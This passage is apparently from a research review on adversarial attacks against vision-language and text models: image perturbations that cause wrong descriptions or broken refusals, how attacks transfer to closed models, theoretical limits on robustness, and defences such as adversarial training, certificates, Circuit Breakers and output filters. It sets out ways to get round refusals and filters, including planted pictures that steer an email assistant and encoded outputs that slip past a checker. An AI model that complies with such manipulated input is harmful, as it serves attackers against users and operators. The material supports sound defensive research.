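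Zini, Addad and Kapusta applied encoder-only attacks to four newer open models in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (August 2026). The encoders held between 1.6 and 18 per cent of the models' parameters, so attacking them alone took much less computation. On Qwen2.5-VL, an encoder-only search took about 100 seconds, while a search through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

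Zini and colleagues aimed either to make the model give any wrong description of a picture or to make it describe a different picture chosen at random. The table gives success rates for a perturbation budget of about 13/255.

| Model | Any wrong description (%) | The chosen description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 41.2 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 9.2 |
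| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 |

It was easy to make a model describe an image wrongly, but much harder to make it give a description the attacker had chosen. Quadrupling the budget raised the success rate on the harder task to 25.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL but left it below 2 per cent for Phi-3.5-Vision. Another language model judged whether two descriptions had the same main idea. A comparison with random noise would have helped to show how often it judged descriptions to be different even without an attack.

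Zini and colleagues attacked each model through its own encoder and left transfer between models to future work. They note that a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses the same encoder as the 3-billion-parameter version they attacked. An image tuned on the small model might therefore also fool the large one. For a closed model, the attacker has to guess whether the company uses a public encoder and whether it has trained that encoder further.

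### Wrong descriptions and broken refusals

A model that mistakes a tank for an ambulance has made a serious error, but it hasn't complied with a request it would normally refuse. Studies often count both kinds of failure as successful attacks, which can make jailbreaks seem to transfer more reliably than they do.

Attacks that change what a model says about a picture seem to transfer more readily. Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed earlier papers and marked four as showing transfer. Three of these are at least partly about making models misdescribe or misclassify pictures, and the fourth is the disputed jailbreak study by Niu and colleagues. Cui and colleagues cite separate work on changing what models recognise in images, including a 2025 paper by Zhaoyi Li and colleagues whose title gives a success rate of over 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

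Similar training probably explains much of this. Developers train different models to describe the same pictures in similar ways, so a change that makes a tank resemble an ambulance to one encoder may do the same to another. Training does not similarly push models to respond alike to a pattern of static that suppresses refusals. In speech attacks, too, the recordings that garbled commands for StableToken transferred much better than the jailbreaks in *AudioJailbreak*.

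A wrong description of an image can be dangerous on its own, for example when a car relies on a model to interpret its camera images or a service uses one to screen uploaded pictures. It can also help an attacker get past refusals when the harmful part of a request is in the image, as in *Jailbreak in Pieces*.

### Does the freedom to change an image make attacks fragile?

When a white-box search has no other constraint, it can stop at the first image that works on the surrogate, the model whose weights the attacker can see. Most such images seem to depend on details that other models don't share. UltraBreak's results on SafeBench support this. Restricting the image lowered the attack's success rate on the surrogate from 90 to 82 per cent but raised the average on the other four models from 52 to 72 per cent.

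But the attacker doesn't always have to give up white-box success to gain transfer, since the restrictions raised both on AdvBench. The restrictions may help by favouring letter-like shapes that many models can recognise, as well as by reducing the number of possible images. An experiment that restricted images equally tightly without favouring recognisable shapes could show which matters more.

How fragile an attack is therefore depends on the image, and attackers can find less fragile images by searching differently. Keeping weights private still gives a company some protection, because even UltraBreak added only 12 points on closed models.

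Hiding a model's weights gives less protection when the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. An attacker could fine-tune the same public model in several ways to get models similar to the private one. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, eight similar models were usually enough to make an image that worked almost as well as a direct attack.

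## Is robustness harder in principle for a model with continuous inputs?

Robustness could be harder for a model with continuous inputs in three ways. More inputs might break the model, an attacker might need less computation to find an input that does, or the developer might have to give up more ordinary accuracy to prevent attacks. Attackers who have the model's weights generally need less computation to find a successful image than a successful text. Most of the mathematical arguments concern whether successful inputs exist, and text-only models are hardly better in this respect. Nobody appears to have compared how much accuracy the same model loses when defended against text attacks and when defended against image attacks.

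### What follows from adding an input

Suppose a developer adds image input to a text model and leaves its answers to messages without images unchanged. Let W be the highest probability of a harmful answer that any permitted input can produce. Then

W(text and images) ≥ W(text only),

because an attacker can still send every message that worked before. This inclusion argument is valid and requires no assumptions about neural networks. It applies equally to a longer context window or a second language.

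The argument matters little for a model that text attacks already break. GCG suffixes alone made Vicuna comply with nearly every request, so images could add almost nothing. The argument matters more for a model that resists text attacks. In Krishnan and colleagues' tests, for example, Gemma 3N largely resisted text suffixes and altered music separately, but not the two together. It also matters when a malicious third party can plant a picture where the model will process it but can't write any of the text.

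The condition that answers to plain text stay unchanged often fails. MiniGPT-4 meets it because its developers froze Vicuna. LLaVA's developers trained the language model further on questions about images, which could make those answers either safer or less safe. A developer who adds images and improves refusal training at the same time may end up with a safer model overall.

### More pixels and larger gradients

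Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument implied that the effect of a tiny change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that the weights shrink as d grows. Developers normally start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the worst direction changes the total by about

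ε · d · (1/√d) = ε · √d.

Doubling the width and height of a picture quadruples d, so the same invisible change has twice the effect.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this rule holds for deep networks of many shapes. Their proof assumes independent random weights, so it strictly applies only before training. It also assumes units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones. It excludes networks with residual connections, which carry signals around a layer. Vision Transformers use these connections.

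The team also tested the rule on trained networks. They enlarged small photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds inputs but no information. After ordinary training, vulnerability grew with √d, although accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same. Training the networks on PGD attacks weakened this growth, at first with almost no loss of accuracy, and eventually removed it.

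On photographs with a true resolution of 256 pixels a side, adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at full size than on shrunken copies. Extra pixels can thus help a defender when they add detail. The √d rule describes how networks behave under common training methods, and developers can reduce the effect through training.

### Rare errors are close to everything

Other theorems start from the data and apply to any model. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used an artificial task with a known solution. They drew points evenly from two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from.

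Suppose a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions. However the errors are arranged, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 per cent, this gives 2.33 / 22.4, or 0.10. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart, so an error is far closer to most points than another random point is. To double the distance to 0.21, the model would have to make about 6,000 times fewer errors.

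The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. A model's errors are as far as possible from other points when they all lie in a cap around one pole. Even then, a cap that covers only 1 per cent of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most of the other points are.

Trained networks came close to this limit. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a gradient search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found none.

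The theorem doesn't make errors unavoidable, because it doesn't apply to a model with no errors. A simpler network that could represent the exact solution learned it perfectly from unlimited data. With a million training examples, most of its 500 learned coefficients were wrong, although it still made no errors on 20 million random points. In another test, Gilmer and colleagues started this network at a perfect solution and continued training. Its average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps a search could find errors. Refusal training may have a similar weakness, because it also rewards good average behaviour and most of its examples don't come from a search for errors.

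High dimension can even help a defender on this task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier that links any two points closer than a fixed threshold. In high dimensions, the distance between two random points on the same sphere is very predictable, about 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer. A threshold just above 1.41 therefore links the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated, even after small changes to the points. This produces a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of training data, while standard networks have great difficulty learning one even when trained against attacks.

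### When adversarial examples are inevitable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that holds even for a perfect classifier. They treat a picture as a point in a cube with one dimension per colour value, each between 0 and 1. The theorem makes two assumptions about a class of pictures:

- The class is spread out, so that its probability density is never more than U times the density of completely random pictures.
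- The classifier gives the class label to at most half of all possible pictures.

A random picture from the class is then either misclassified or within a distance ε of a picture with another label, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this form, which corrects a slip in the original exponent. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes.

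For the most spread-out class possible, U is 1, and setting ε to 1 gives 1 − 0.043 / 6.28, or 99.3 per cent. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 1 amounts to changing each colour value by two-thirds of one level out of 255. If a class of pictures looked like random static, a change of that size could alter the label of nearly every picture in it.

The theorem is much weaker for a budget that limits each colour value separately, as most image attacks do. The same formula applies, but ε is the largest change to any one value. At ε = 16/255, even with U equal to 1, the formula gives a probability of at least −1.5, which guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues found examples that nearly match the formula, so a better proof couldn't improve it much in general. A better proof can give a stronger guarantee when the classifier assigns only a small share of the cube to the class.

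### Real pictures don't fill the cube

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of that part by drawing the tightest box they could around the pictures in each class. For photographs of vegetable seeds, 96 pixels a side, their average figure implies that U is at least about 10^34,900. The theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 160, when no two pictures of that size can be more than 166 apart.

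The estimate is rough because the team made about 30,000 pictures per class by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering 300 photographs, and a box around that many points in 27,648 dimensions may miss much of what the class could contain. Even so, U would have to be tens of thousands of orders of magnitude smaller for the theorem to apply to faint changes. Work by Pal and colleagues, which the same study summarises, shows that a robust classifier can exist if each class is packed tightly enough and lies far enough from the others, but nobody knows whether classes of photographs are far enough apart.

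Shafahi and colleagues also showed that the number of pixels does not determine the limit on robustness. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the picture. Ordinary training still produced more fragile classifiers for the larger pictures. In another test, classifiers of small colour photographs were far easier to attack than classifiers of enlarged digits with almost the same number of values, which the team attributes to the greater variety of the photographs.

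Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues nevertheless found that attacks became easier as resolution rose. They trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four sizes. For a classifier built on CLIP's encoder, an average change of a third of a colour level fooled it on 90 per cent of pictures at 64 by 64 pixels. At 400 by 400, a tenth of a level had the same effect. CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224, so the encoder received the same number of values at both sizes, but networks of other designs also became easier to attack. The study does not establish whether the pictures or the networks caused the trend.

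In classifiers with 10 to 30 labels, forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more change to the input than forcing any wrong label, and the difference shrank as resolution rose. Zini and colleagues had much less success forcing chosen descriptions, which suggests that the finding doesn't carry over to free text.

Human vision is another reason to doubt that high dimension alone makes robustness impossible. People recognise objects in sharp photographs at least as well as in blurred ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that higher resolution should help, and that researchers should look for the fault in the classifiers. The comparison with people is limited, though, because nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so human vision has never faced a white-box attack.

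### The same geometry in text

Some of this geometry applies to refusals, and it isn't confined to continuous inputs. Suppose that a share v of all possible pictures would make a model comply with a certain harmful request. The inequality behind Shafahi and colleagues' theorem implies that half of all possible pictures lie within a distance of

−Φ⁻¹(v) / √(2π)

of one that works. If v is one in a million, the distance is 4.75 / 2.51, or 1.9. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is an average change of about 1.2 colour levels. If v is one in 10^100, the average change is still only 5.6 levels. Nearly all possible pictures look like static, so the result doesn't describe photographs, but a malicious user can start from static.

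Shafahi and colleagues also give an inequality for attacks that change only a few values, by any amount. It works for tokens too, because one can divide the range from 0 to 1 into as many equal slices as the vocabulary has entries and let each slice stand for a token. If a share v of all strings of n tokens would break a refusal, at least half of all strings are within k token changes of one that does, where

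k = √(n · ln(2/v)).

If v is one in a million, k is at most about 120 for a random string of 1,000 tokens and about 1,200 for one of 100,000. That is 12 per cent of the tokens in the shorter string but only 1.2 per cent in the longer one, so long prompts have the same kind of weakness as large pictures. Nobody knows the true value of v for any model.

So the geometry gives no strong reason to think that successful inputs exist for images but not for text. It also doesn't show how long an attacker would take to find one. Shafahi and colleagues list one way a system could be safe in practice even though adversarial examples exist, which is that they could be too hard to compute. Text gives a developer some protection of this kind.

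### A user who can send any picture

Theorems about small changes to an input mainly apply to a malicious third party, whose picture has to look ordinary. A malicious user's picture doesn't have to resemble a photograph, so a proof that every picture that works as an attack is far from every photograph would not protect a company from this user.

The theorems also assume that the right answer depends on the picture. If someone types a request for help with a crime, the model should refuse whatever picture comes with it. A model that decided whether to refuse from the text alone would be immune to every adversarial image sent with such a request, however many pixels the image had. This is consistent with Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, which covers only labels that the classifier gives to at most half of all pictures, because this model would refuse for all of them.

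Such a design wouldn't work when the harmful part of the request is in the picture, as in Shayegani and colleagues' attack, because the model has to interpret the picture before it can tell whether to refuse. It could decline to process unfamiliar pictures, and Shafahi and colleagues note that allowing a "don't know" answer can avoid their bounds. But a third party could then alter ordinary pictures until the model rejected them, which would make the service less useful.

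### A limit that applies to text alone

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which no developer can make a text-only model safe against every prompt. Within its framework, if a model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompts can trigger that behaviour, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore still leaves the model open to some prompts.

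The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Let w be the weight of the bad part before the prompt. Each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which part is writing. If every sentence is e^β times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one, then after n sentences

ln(odds of the bad part) = ln(w / (1 − w)) + n · β.

If w is one in a million, the first term is −13.8. With β equal to 1, 14 sentences bring the odds to about even and 19 bring the bad part's weight above 99 per cent. Making w a thousand times smaller adds only seven sentences to the number needed. Wolf and colleagues see the same process when people get round a chatbot's refusals by drawing it into a malicious role.

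Several of these assumptions may not hold. A real model is a single network and may not respond to evidence as a mixture would. The proof also requires the two parts to stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. Refusal training might do more than lower w. For example, Qi, Panda and colleagues changed how a model responds to the evidence by training it to return to refusing after a harmful opening. A company can also limit the length of prompts or filter them.

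A probability above zero is a weak condition, because a language model normally gives every possible string some probability. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a coherent bad part survives training. If it does, even a text-only model has no guarantee of robustness in principle, though images may still make the attack much easier.

### Training against attacks

A developer can use gradients too. In adversarial training, each step first looks for the most damaging change to a training picture and then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. In Malik and colleagues' notation, the aim is

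minimise over θ: the average of [ max L(θ; x + δ, p, y) over |δ| ≤ ε ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for the picture, δ for the change, p for the prompt and y for the right answer. The inner search raises the loss because this attacker wants a wrong answer.

Continuous inputs make the inner search practical. Malik and colleagues used three PGD steps per example, which take about as much computation as nine forward passes. A full 500-step GCG search for a text suffix takes about as much as 257,500 forward passes, by the estimates given earlier. A developer could shorten the text search, but it would then produce weaker attacks to train on.

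A developer of a text-only model can avoid most of this computation, because the model converts text into continuous embeddings. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained five text models against changes to their embeddings. The models became substantially more resistant to GCG and two other text attacks and remained useful for ordinary requests. Easily computed gradients therefore also help the defender of a text-only model, while an attacker who can only type still has to find real tokens. This weakens the idea that continuous inputs help attackers and defenders equally.

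Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* that training a large vision-language model to resist attacks from the start still takes too much computation and data to be practical. Most developers of defences therefore retrain only the image encoder and put it back into an existing model.

### How much accuracy does robustness cost?

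Malik and colleagues' June 2026 study gives some of the best recent evidence. They built versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different encoders and attacked them with full access to the weights, changing each colour value by at most 8/255 to try to cause any wrong caption or answer. For captioning, the table gives the average score for similarity to human-written captions on two sets of tests. For questions about pictures, it gives the average accuracy in per cent on four sets.

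| Version of LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary encoder, model trained against attacks | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5 | 0 |
| FARE, an encoder retrained to stay close to CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Encoder trained against attacks on web-scale data | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
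| The same encoder, model also trained against attacks | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The most robust version lost 5 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures but kept 30 points under attack, while the ordinary model kept none. It still lost about two-fifths of its accuracy to changes of 8/255. The encoder mattered most. Training the rest of the model against attacks with an ordinary encoder badly damaged the model and gave no protection. Retraining the robust encoder along with the rest of the model also reduced the captioning score under attack, from 43.5 to 35.1.

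Malik and colleagues also paired altered images with harmful prompts, since an attack that causes wrong captions doesn't necessarily break refusals. They report that their robust models, which had no training on jailbreaks, produced substantially less toxic text than ordinary ones at every attack strength they tested. This is likely because a robust encoder leaves the attacker fewer vectors to choose from. However, that protection depends on the change to the image being small, and the training used changes of at most 4/255.

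The accuracy cost may also reflect current methods more than any fundamental limit. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder one after another with the matching parts of FARE. Replacing only the first layer, which converts patches into vectors, raised accuracy under attack from zero to 55.0 per cent on one set of pictures. Replacing the next attention step as well raised it to 80.7 per cent. Changes to the deeper layers mostly reduced accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

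Nie and colleagues then left CLIP's weights unchanged, blurred the input slightly and added a fixed signal to the first block of the encoder. Averaged over 16 image datasets, accuracy was 10.8 per cent higher than with FARE without an attack and 4.4 per cent higher under attack. Some of the accuracy lost with FARE was therefore avoidable, but this doesn't show that a model can be made robust without losing any accuracy. None of these studies measured how much accuracy would be lost by giving a model equal protection against text attacks.

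Adding random noise to images before the model receives them takes less effort than retraining. In Malik and colleagues' tests, it brought an ordinary model's performance under attack close to that of the robust models, even when the attacker planned for noise in general. They warn that the benefit doesn't hold against an attacker who has full knowledge and adapts completely to the defence.

### Guarantees for small changes

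Defences that survive today's attacks may fail against better ones, so some researchers look for proofs instead. A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a model's decision. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, no change smaller than

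σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

With noise of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99 per cent of noisy copies agreeing, the guarantee covers a distance of 0.58. This protection is real but small. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it amounts to less than half a colour level per value, while an attacker who may change each value by up to 16/255 can reach a distance of 24. The average distortion in Carlini and colleagues' attacks was larger than 0.58 on every model, so most of those pictures would probably fall outside the guarantee. The method also certifies only a single decision, such as whether a picture is safe, so it can't directly certify everything a chatbot might write.

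Other certificates have similar limits. Shafahi and colleagues note that several early methods proved robustness only for training examples, and that this robustness often failed to generalize to new ones. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives a general method for building classifiers with guaranteed robustness, but on Gilmer and colleagues' two-spheres problem the guarantee covers smaller input changes than the best possible classifier would withstand.

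Text can have certificates too. Suppose a filter flags a harmful request on its own, and an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to it. The operator can run the filter on the full prompt and on 20 shortened versions, each with one more token removed from the end. One of these 21 versions must be the original request, so the filter will catch it. This method, called erase-and-check, gives a guarantee against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, at the risk of more false alarms. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who rewords the request, just as an image certificate gives none against a user who submits an entirely new picture.

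### Circuit Breakers and free vectors

The Circuit Breakers defence does not need a perturbation budget, because it acts on what the model is about to write. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* and reported that it let a vision-language model reliably withstand images tuned to produce harmful content. Rando and colleagues' tests on Chameleon give this some independent support.

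The original study also claimed strong resistance to attacks that tune embeddings freely. But in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made a few simple changes to the embedding-space attack and raised its success rate to 100 per cent. The earlier attack had failed because of its settings, much as weak text attacks had once failed on Vicuna.

This shows that successful inputs to the language model still exist behind the defence, and that a better image search might find some of them. Images may still be unable to defeat the defence, because there may be no picture that produces the vectors the search found.

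### Checking the answer

A filter that reads the model's answer works the same way whether the attack came through text, an image or a recording. The filter receives ordinary text, so an attacker can't send it a tuned picture directly. Adding an image input therefore doesn't weaken this defence the way it weakens the model's own refusals.

The protection is incomplete because an attacker can make the model write its answer in a code that the filter doesn't recognise. Continuous inputs might also help the attacker, because Fort's results suggest that free vectors can make a model output long, exact strings. An image with even part of that control could make the model add a suffix tuned to mislead the filter, though the attacker would need a good copy of the filter to tune it.

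An attack is harder to filter out when the model's output looks harmless, such as an email assistant's command to forward a message. A filter that checks only the command can't distinguish one the owner requested from one caused by a planted picture. The assistant can still ask the owner for confirmation before sending anything, and this check doesn't depend on the input channel either.
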